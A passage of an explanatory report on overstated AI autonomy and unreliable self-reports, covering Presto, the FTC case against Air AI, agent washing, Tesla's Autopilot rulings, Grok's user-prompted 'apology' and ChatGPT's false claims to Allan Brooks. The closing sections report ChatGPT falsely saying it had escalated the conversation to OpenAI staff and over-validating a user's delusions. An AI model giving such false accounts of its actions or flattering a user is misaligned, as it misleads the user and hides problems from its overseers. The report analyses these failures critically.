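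Part of the answer may be that Presto removed the workers and accepted more mistakes. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, chief executive Lefevre argued that remote workers stepped in too often, which lowered the system's measured efficiency and kept it from learning from unusual orders. If he was right, the workers had been slowing the development they were meant to support. Presto warned restaurants in the test that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first. Removing the workers would also have made the old measure accurate, because an order completed without restaurant staff would then be one that no employee handled.

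### Air AI: a product that allegedly did not do the job

Air AI, a company in Arizona, sold "conversational AI" as a replacement for human sales and customer-service staff. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sued Air AI, five related companies and three of their owners in August 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the defendants took about $19 million from customers, many of them small businesses or people hoping to start one.

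Air AI claimed that its software needed "zero management" and could hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes, sound like a real person, and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". The FTC alleged that some buyers never received the software. Those who did found that it often failed at basic tasks such as placing calls, booking appointments and taking down email addresses. To get it working, they had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask.

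One buyer spent months preparing to demonstrate the software to a building company. It was supposed to answer questions about a few floor plans and arrange meetings. Instead, it read out parts of the script that were not meant for callers, hung up moments after people answered, and made up replies when the script had none. He decided he could not show it to the company.

The complaint does not allege that hidden workers were making the calls. Its allegations of falsehood concern three subjects:

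- **Earnings.** Air AI told buyers that they could quickly recover what they had paid and earn far more, in some cases millions of dollars. Most did not make the money it promised.
- **Refunds.** It guaranteed buyers their money back if they missed certain earnings targets or, under some contracts, for any reason. It rarely paid.
- **The product.** It misrepresented how well its services performed and what they could do.

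The first two subjects each have their own count under the FTC Act, the general law against deceptive business practices. The claims about the product appear only in a count under the telemarketing rules, which also covers refunds and earnings. The fourth count concerns business opportunities, a legal category that included Air AI's licences to resell its software. In it, the FTC accuses the company of withholding documents that sellers must give to buyers and of misstating earnings and refund terms. The case was therefore about much more than exaggerated autonomy, and the refund claims alone could have broken the law even if the software had worked perfectly.

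National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) dates the settlement announcement to March 24, 2026. According to the FTC, the proposed order would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. It also includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay. They owe $50,000, or about 26 cents for every $100 that customers allegedly lost.

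A buyer could have discovered Air AI's alleged faults by trying the software. But a tester who ordered a burger through Presto Voice and received the right one would not have learned who had entered the order. A buyer who wants to know whether people are doing the work has to inspect the process or ask about staffing.

### Agent washing and the missing definition of "agent"

Agent washing means selling a product as an autonomous AI agent when it is not one. Gartner (2025), a technology research and advisory firm, used the term in a press release on June 25, 2025, to describe the rebranding of older products, such as chatbots and scripted office automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". The trade publication ITPro credited Gartner with the term, but Gartner did not claim in the release to have coined it, and others may have used it earlier.

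Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real", but its release did not explain how it arrived at the number. ITPro incorrectly reported the figure as 130 products, though one company can sell several. The estimate is now well over a year old and is a poor guide to today's market.

Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, has since widened the term to cover overstated autonomy, reliability or business results, as well as failure to disclose the risks of agents that do work. One of its examples, "a human-in-the-loop workflow that is presented as fully autonomous", fits Presto's statements well. Gartner's definition does not fit them, because it covers old products with new labels and Presto Voice was a new product. (Presto itself used the word "agents" for the workers.) Air AI also fits the wider definition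 if the FTC's allegations are correct. The term itself has no legal force. The SEC and the FTC relied on existing laws against misleading statements, which apply whether a company calls its product an agent, an assistant or, as with Tesla's driver assistance, an autopilot.

Debevoise also advises that if an agent needs approval before sending anything outside the company, the seller should not market that function as autonomous. Many sellers of marketing software take a looser view. According to Amazon Ads' *What is agentic AI*, a guide for advertisers, agentic systems launch campaigns and make changes "without waiting for human approval on every action", with oversight kept for critical decisions. But Amazon Ads tells advertisers in a trial of the chat version of its own Ads Agent that they will review and approve changes before these take effect. The definition of agentic AI on that product's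 page includes "advertisers' approval".

Klaviyo, which sells software for email and text-message marketing, has called its marketing agent an "autonomous teammate" while asking users to review and approve its campaigns. On its product page for an agent named Composer, *The AI marketing agent that knows your business and does the work*, the company promises users "the opportunity to review customer-facing work before it goes live". Adobe describes agents that make decisions and act for marketers under human guidance. Salesforce imagines several agents passing work to one another while a person oversees performance and major decisions. Guidance and oversight could mean approving every email or reading a monthly report.

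In a November 2026 essay, the consultant Shelly Palmer made the same complaint, arguing that "agentic marketing" means whatever the seller needs it to mean. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) lists the questions he suggests buyers ask: who decides the steps, who approves the actions, whether the system learns, and whom it works for. Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising industry's technical standards body, praised the essay and added that his organisation also sees "APIs being relabeled as agents". An API is an ordinary interface that lets one program call another. Rijo points out that Palmer did not test any product against the four questions.

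An "opportunity to review" could mean that the software waits for the user's approval, or that it proceeds unless the user objects. A buyer can find out fairly easily by preparing a campaign for a few test addresses, leaving it unapproved, and checking whether the emails arrive.

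## Tesla's driver assistance: product names and the driver's duty to supervise

Diners lost very little by wrongly thinking that a machine was taking their order at a Presto drive-through, but a driver who wrongly thinks the car is watching the road can kill someone. Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" for its driver assistance in 2014 and added "Full Self-Driving" in 2016, although both products required the driver to supervise throughout. The long argument over these names has produced some of the best evidence on how a product's name affects beliefs about who is in control.

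### What Level 2 asks of the driver

Both products are Level 2 systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering body that sets standards for vehicles. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to step in at any moment. The table is based on a summary in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund.

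| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with one part of driving, such as steering or speed | Drive and supervise |
| 2 | Helps with several parts at once | Watch the road and stay engaged |
| 3 | Does all the driving and watches the road | Stand by to take over if the system fails or asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain places or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
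| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here because it determines who has to notice a problem. At Level 3 the system monitors the road and can prompt the driver to take over, while at Level 2 the driver must spot hazards, even if the car has driven the last fifty miles without a mistake. The two levels can feel much the same to the driver until something goes wrong.

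Decision authority at Level 2 is therefore split between the software and the driver. The software makes most of the small choices about steering and speed. The driver can stop or reverse any of them, but has to be watching the road to know when to do so.

### What drivers thought the names meant

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey that IIHS ran in 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. It asked about the names of five Level 2 systems then on the market: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. Each driver answered questions about two randomly chosen names, so about 800 people answered for each name. The interviewers did not mention the brand or describe what the system did, and asked only whether particular behaviours would be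 safe while it was operating.

Of the people asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. With samples of this size, a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. "Autopilot" had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, including reading a book and texting, while the other four names differed less from one another.

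According to IIHS, Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature. Yet people who had only the names to go on were more willing to let go of the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

The telephone survey measured what people inferred from the system's name, not how Tesla owners drove, and few respondents had ever driven a car with such a system. Tesla has since withdrawn the name in the United States and Canada.

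Tesla had published a survey of its own two years earlier, after German regulators called the name misleading. The company said that 98% of the German customers surveyed understood what Autopilot did and what its limits were (Korosec, *Tesla to Germany*, 2016). The results came from online interviews of about three minutes with 675 Tesla owners (puls Marktforschung, *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot*, 2016). The two surveys do not contradict each other, because owners may well understand a system better than people who have just heard its name. But people are poor judges of their own understanding, and a short survey done for the manufacturer is weak evidence that nearly all owners knew the limits.

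In real life, drivers also see manuals, advertisements and warnings, and an experiment in Maryland tested how much these matter. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, researchers taught people about a Level 2 system through a printed guide, a video or an in-person lesson. Some participants received training that stressed the system's capabilities and how much work it would save them, while for others it stressed the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility. The researchers then asked participants what they believed about the system before letting them drive it on a highway.

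Even small differences in the information people receive about a partially automated driving system can strongly affect what they expect of it, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). The foundation concluded that information for buyers has to be balanced as well as technically accurate. By that standard, a correct sentence in the manual would not make up for an optimistic product name.

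A driver who accepts the duty to supervise may still not know what the car is doing. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. The car's display has a steering-wheel icon that is green when lane-keeping is active and grey when it is inactive. Most volunteers without training had trouble telling when lane-keeping was inactive. A short introduction to the icons helped many notice, though they often could not explain why it had stopped. With or without the training, most struggled to understand what was happening when a car ahead was still too far away for the system to detect.

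Crash investigations have found behaviour that matches the beliefs reported in these studies. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under the side of a lorry in Florida, killing its driver. Investigators' preliminary findings were that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. In 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles after the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, found that Autopilot did too little to guard against misuse, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. None of this proves that the name caused a particular crash, since a driver may stop paying attention simply because the car has been driving well.

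### The California ruling

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. It objected to the two product names and to a sentence that Tesla had used since May 2021, mainly on its website, describing a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not do that when Tesla advertised them, and still could not when the DMV ruled.

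An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on November 20. She considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of what people exposed to it believed. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, she found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, because the word can also mean an aircraft system that still needs a pilot. She nevertheless held that Tesla's use of it belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition" of exploiting ambiguity to mislead customers. She judged "Full Self-Driving" more harshly, calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

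Her test was what a reasonable consumer would believe. In a passage the Daily Dot quotes, she wrote that such a person would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a human driver's "constant, undivided attention". That belief is the confusion between Levels 2 and 3. A buyer who thought the driver could look away for a while was misled, even if they still expected the car to need a driver.

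Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that the sentence about trips with no action required described its plans for the future. The judge rejected the second argument because the sentence was in the present tense. Tesla also said that the DMV had taken its statements out of context and ignored its warnings, and that the First Amendment protected its advertising. After the ruling, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem".

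On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced her proposed penalty, which was to suspend Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. The judge had also considered making Tesla pay money back, but buyers' losses had not been quantified in the case.

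Tesla complied. In January 2026 it dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026). It also replaced the $8,000 one-off purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on February 17 that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already renamed Full Self-Driving "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

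The new name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), puts the driver's duty in brackets after two words that seem to deny it. It is an improvement, because a buyer now learns from the name that somebody has to supervise, though not that supervising means watching the road the whole time. A cheap way to test the name would be to follow Teoh's survey design and ask a few hundred drivers who have heard only the new name whether they could safely read a book while using the system. The answer matters to many people, since Tesla counted 1.48 million active subscriptions to the product in the second quarter of 2026, up 56% in a year.

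### Tesla's lawsuit and the value of a warning

Tesla complied with the DMV's order but challenged it in court. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The DMV said it would defend the judge's decision in court. The finding against Tesla stands unless the court sets it aside.

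Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never showed that any Californian was confused. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company says it states repeatedly in its marketing and manuals that the systems are not autonomous. It also says nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings.

This is a serious objection to the telephone survey, whose respondents saw no warnings, but it is less convincing against the evidence at the hearing. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that a poll presented there by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is sharply critical of Tesla on this subject, and "partly confused" could cover anything from a vague doubt to a dangerous mistake. But if the figure is roughly right,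 the lack of complaints proves little, because people who misunderstand a product usually do not realize that they do.

The same warnings have helped Tesla elsewhere. Two weeks before the DMV's decision, the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected investors' claims that chief executive Elon Musk had misrepresented the technology. The judges noted that Tesla had said the cars needed a "fully attentive driver" (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal*, 2025). They read Musk as promising that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, not that the car drove better than a person. The two outcomes are compatible because investors and car buyers were suing over different statements, and a disclaimer can make a safety claim accurate while still leaving a product's name misleading.

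A third dispute is over which buyers saw Tesla's self-driving claims. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed some buyers to sue Tesla as a group over those claims. The judge relied on the fact that Tesla sells directly to the public, without independent dealers, which made its website the main source of detailed information for buyers (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit to undo that decision, arguing that nothing proves every member of the group saw the statement at issue (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

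### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

In the Florida crash, McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla said he had accepted responsibility from the first day and that the plaintiffs had invented a story to blame the car. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the same thing in a later Texas crash, in which a driver overrode the system with the accelerator and the Tesla ran into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman.

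*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, which leaves 67% for the driver. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the verdict against Tesla to $243 million.

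The two sides disagree about how much of this Tesla would have to pay even if the verdict survives. Before the trial, they agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla says this limits punitive damages to about $129 million, three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full compensatory damages of $129 million, or $387 million. The jury awarded much less than that in punitive damages, so on their reading Tesla would owe the full $243 million.

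The jury was not asked to judge the name "Autopilot" by itself. It accepted that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. The plaintiffs said it lacked three safeguards, which U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) lists while arguing that Tesla should win:

- geofencing, which would have stopped the driver from using Autopilot on that road;
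- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

A warning in a manual works much like an instructed limit, except that a person has to follow it instead of a model. Geofencing is an enforced limit, because the software won't switch on outside permitted areas, regardless of where the driver is looking. The plaintiffs argued, in effect, that Tesla had relied on instructions when it could have built in enforcement.

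The Chamber, a business federation that wrote the brief with three other industry groups, replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says the three safeguards were not standard in the industry, and that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for threats that are not there. It also says drivers already knew they had to pay attention.

Some of this is persuasive. A driver who is pressing the accelerator has taken back part of the control, and it is hard to say that he expected the car to manage its own speed. But Cadillac's Super Cruise already had a camera that monitored the driver's gaze, so that safeguard was available, though not yet common. In a survey from the year before, almost half of those asked about "Autopilot" thought they could let go of the wheel, which casts doubt on the claim that everyone knew the rules. One of Florida's tests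 for a defective product is whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a product's name helps shape that expectation.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with the July briefs as the latest entry. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle this case for $60 million, but by late February it had settled at least four other Autopilot crash cases.

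### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The 48% of drivers who would have let go of the wheel made a mistake similar to that of the customer in the invented shop, who read "I've approved your refund" and assumed the refund was settled. Both relied on wording that had no connection with what the software was able or allowed to do. A manual or refund policy could contain accurate information without correcting that first impression.

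Tesla, however, used only two names and a few sentences of marketing, which a judge could read in a week. A chatbot writes new sentences about itself in every conversation, so even if its company chose a modest product name, customers could still read false statements about who approved their refunds. But a chatbot can also explain, at the moment it matters, that a member of staff will decide, whereas the volunteers watching the Mercedes display had to work out what a grey icon meant.

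Driving also has an agreed scale of automation, the SAE levels. Because everyone in the California case could classify Tesla's products as Level 2, the judge could compare what the names implied with a published description of the driver's duties. Chat products have no equivalent scale, and the word "agent" has no settled meaning that a regulator could hold a seller to. The SAE scale would be difficult to copy because a single chat product can have very different authority over different actions. The shop's chatbot, for example, would need one level for a $30 refund and another for a $400 one.

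The most important difference is who supervises. At Level 2, the driver who may be misled by the name is also the only safeguard, so a false belief about the car can leave it unsupervised. The shop's customer has no duty to supervise the chatbot, and even if she is sure it has approved her $400, an employee will still check the claim before any money is paid.

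## Grok and ChatGPT: what chatbots say about their own powers

Around New Year 2026, news outlets attributed an apology to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Nobody at xAI wrote the apology, whereas people at Tesla wrote the product names and marketing that the California judge ruled on. A chatbot can produce text about safeguards, internal reports or its own identity that reads like a company announcement. Such text is weak evidence of what the company has decided or what the chatbot can do, unless the software gives the model accurate information on the subject.

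### Grok's apology

Grok replies to users publicly on X, the social network that xAI owned. In late December 2025 a user asked it to put two young girls in "sexy underwear", and it generated and posted the image. A user then asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note, signed "Grok", expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

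Another prompt asked for "a defiant non-apology". According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*, the reply called the image "just pixels" and suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. The same account posted all of these replies, and their tone depended on the request, not on any change of mind at xAI.

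Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, lists headlines that treated the first reply as news from the company. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, Reuters wrote that "Grok says" lapses in safeguards had led to the images, and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. Reuters later changed its headline and added its own reporting. In *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), Ars Technica noted that a user had requested the apology but still wrote that Grok had "admitted" generating the images.

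xAI itself said almost nothing. Reuters asked it for comment and received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". By January 2, Ars Technica had looked through the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk without finding any official acknowledgement. Four days later, Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, reported that the company still had not made a statement. Lorenz quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters who asked for comment, were brushed off, and had only Grok's reply to print. Molloy thinks they should have led with the brush-off.

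Grok's note was not a company apology because nobody at xAI had written or approved it. Molloy and Lorenz both argue that Grok cannot apologise because it isn't conscious, but this seems to be the wrong reason. xAI's automatic email wasn't conscious either, but it counted as the company's response because somebody there had set it up to answer the press. And a conscious employee with no authority to speak for xAI could not have apologised on its behalf.

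### Who could change the safeguards

Users decided which images to request, but xAI decided which requests Grok would refuse and whether the results would appear in public. According to Molloy, xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" that allowed sexually suggestive content in the summer of 2025. Musk blamed "user requests" and hostile manipulation of prompts, according to Techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*, an unofficial copy of a report by The Verge. Users did request every image, but only xAI could block such requests for everyone.

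On January 14, X's safety team announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company had already limited image generation and editing the week before. TechSpot reports that the new rules also restricted the account's image features to paying subscribers, and DW adds that X blocked some image generation based on the user's location.

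The block did not work everywhere at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that users could still undress people in pictures, and The Verge's reporters did so on the day of the announcement with a free account in the separate Grok app. X had described a limit on the Grok account, so it may have blocked the edits there but not in the app, much as the Plan setting in the coding tool OpenCode closed one route and left another open.

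Grok could have produced the same apology whether or not anyone at xAI was already reviewing the safeguards. Days later, Grok took under five minutes to publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress, according to a WIRED count quoted by Techdirt. Anyone who relied on the reports of an urgent fix that week would have been badly misled.

### xAI's explanation in July 2025

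Six months earlier, xAI had given a much more useful account of another failure. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Grok later explained the name as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*.

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the underlying language model (statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). "Upstream" here means that the code runs before the model and helps assemble the text it receives. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, this code had put an outdated instruction into the system prompt, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context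 of posts on X, including extremist ones.

xAI also gave times that outsiders could compare with the posts. The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and was active for 16 hours. It would therefore have ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8, which roughly fits NPR's report that Grok seemed to stop posting text that afternoon. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt.

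This statement attributed the decision to code that xAI's staff controlled, so outsiders could ask who had approved the change, and members of Congress did. In May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt for an earlier series of offensive posts and promised that nobody could change the prompt without review. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks the company had actually introduced.

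The company's account may still have been incomplete. NPR points to another instruction, added to the system prompt the weekend before, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on July 8. According to Maginative, Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the cause was independent of the model. Probably the instructions triggered the posts and the model's training determined how bad they became.

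An engineer with access to the system could test each of these explanations by removing an instruction or replacing the model and running the same prompts again, but could not test "pure satire."

xAI posted its July statement on Grok's own X account, and KOST 103.5's headline called it the chatbot's apology. The same account therefore carried official company statements and text that any user could order. A careful reader could tell them apart, since the July statement was a thread about an outage and the later apology was a reply to a user's prompt, but a screenshot would hide that difference. A separate account for company statements would have been clearer.

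### ChatGPT and the report that nobody received

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks, its replies convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments. He wrote to security agencies in two countries. He began to let go of the belief after Google's chatbot, Gemini, put the chance that it was true close to zero. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) gives his account.

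Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another exchange it wrote that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for proof, it listed the categories of harm in the supposed report and wrote that OpenAI's staff would review the session manually.

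With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words. He knew that when he left the company, ChatGPT could not do what it claimed, but he found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had since added the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

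ChatGPT falsely claimed that it had escalated the conversation, which it had no means of doing. It also made a claim about automatic flags that it could not check. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Adler found that ChatGPT cannot tell whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, goes further and concludes that nothing had happened. That may be right, but a moderation system could in principle have flagged the chat without ChatGPT being notified.

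OpenAI did have software that could have alerted staff. It had developed and released classifiers that look for replies likely to reinforce delusions, and Adler ran them on one of Brooks's conversations. They marked 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages as over-validating him and more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement. Adler told Nolan that this signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process. If so, the classifiers could not have sent a conversation to a reviewer until staff connected them.

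Brooks also wrote to customer support, whose staff could escalate his report. According to his complaint, it took several emails to get an answer from a person. Adler found many of the responses generic or misdirected, including advice on personalisation settings. One support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks wrote to support despite ChatGPT's false assurance, but another user might have believed OpenAI already had the report and waited.

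Brooks's lawyers treat some of ChatGPT's text much as the newspapers treated Grok's. After Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight" and listed the harm he had suffered, including skipped meals. The complaint presents this as a sign that the product and OpenAI were aware of what he was going through. The list suggests that those details were in the transcript or saved memory, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI had read them. Whether a company is legally responsible for its chatbot's false statements is a separate question, which a tribunal had to decide in the Air Canada case.

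### A new model in an old conversation

Brooks knew he was using ChatGPT, but a user may not know which ChatGPT model wrote a particular reply, because the conversation continues when the model changes.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gives the reason: in OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the router described earlier. The statement from ChatGPT's head that Willison reproduced responded to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following.

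OpenAI had already tried to withdraw GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. According to OpenAI (2026), users said they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, or needed time to move their work. Some had become attached to it. In a post that Brooks's complaint quotes, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

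OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The table lists the dates of the main changes, taken from the company's announcements, its *Model Release Notes* and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | What happened to the user's choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | Announced safety routing to reasoning models | The router could override it for sensitive messages |
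| October 3, 2025 | Began routing sensitive conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead | The router could still override a choice of GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ordinary chats | Old conversations continued on newer models by default |
| March 11, 2026 | Retired the GPT-5.1 models | Existing conversations moved automatically to newer models |
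| April 3, 2026 | Ended GPT-4o's use in custom chatbots on business accounts | GPT-4o was no longer available on any ChatGPT plan |

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's February retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people might have wanted it, because only paying users could select it. Santa Clara University noted in late 2025 that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. 0.1% of that would be 800,000 people, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a week.

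The strong reactions show that many users notice a change of style, but they can't tell from the style alone whether a router has switched them to another model, the company has updated the same model, or the model has written an unusual reply. Sending a person in distress to a more careful model is defensible, and OpenAI had announced it in advance. But a person in the middle of a conversation may not have read the announcement, and OpenAI's main assurance was that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

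That assurance may have a gap because the router chooses a model for each message. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement and the router sends the message to GPT-5. The user finds the reply cold and asks, "Which model are you?" This question isn't sensitive, so the router may send it back to GPT-4o, which could correctly identify itself and leave the user thinking that GPT-4o had written the cold reply. A software-generated label on each reply showing which model wrote it would avoid the problem.

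### Why a chatbot's account of its authority is weak evidence

A language model has three sources of information about its own powers. The first is its training, which usually ended before the product took its current form and may include many messages in which customer-service workers say they have escalated a complaint. The second is its context, the text that the product assembles for each reply. The third is the results of its tools, such as a confirmation that a claim has reached the payment system.

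The decision about a safeguard usually lies outside all three. In July 2025 the outdated instruction was in Grok's context, so Grok could in principle have quoted it accurately. But it could not have reliably reported who added the instruction, whether anyone had approved it, or when the company would remove it, unless that information was also in its context. xAI's engineers could find out by reading the code and its history.

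When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT had no tool for contacting OpenAI's staff and so no result to report. It did not disclose this and answered with more detail, which made its claim sound better supported without adding any evidence. Adler's experience suggests that even expert readers can find it hard to judge such claims from the wording alone.

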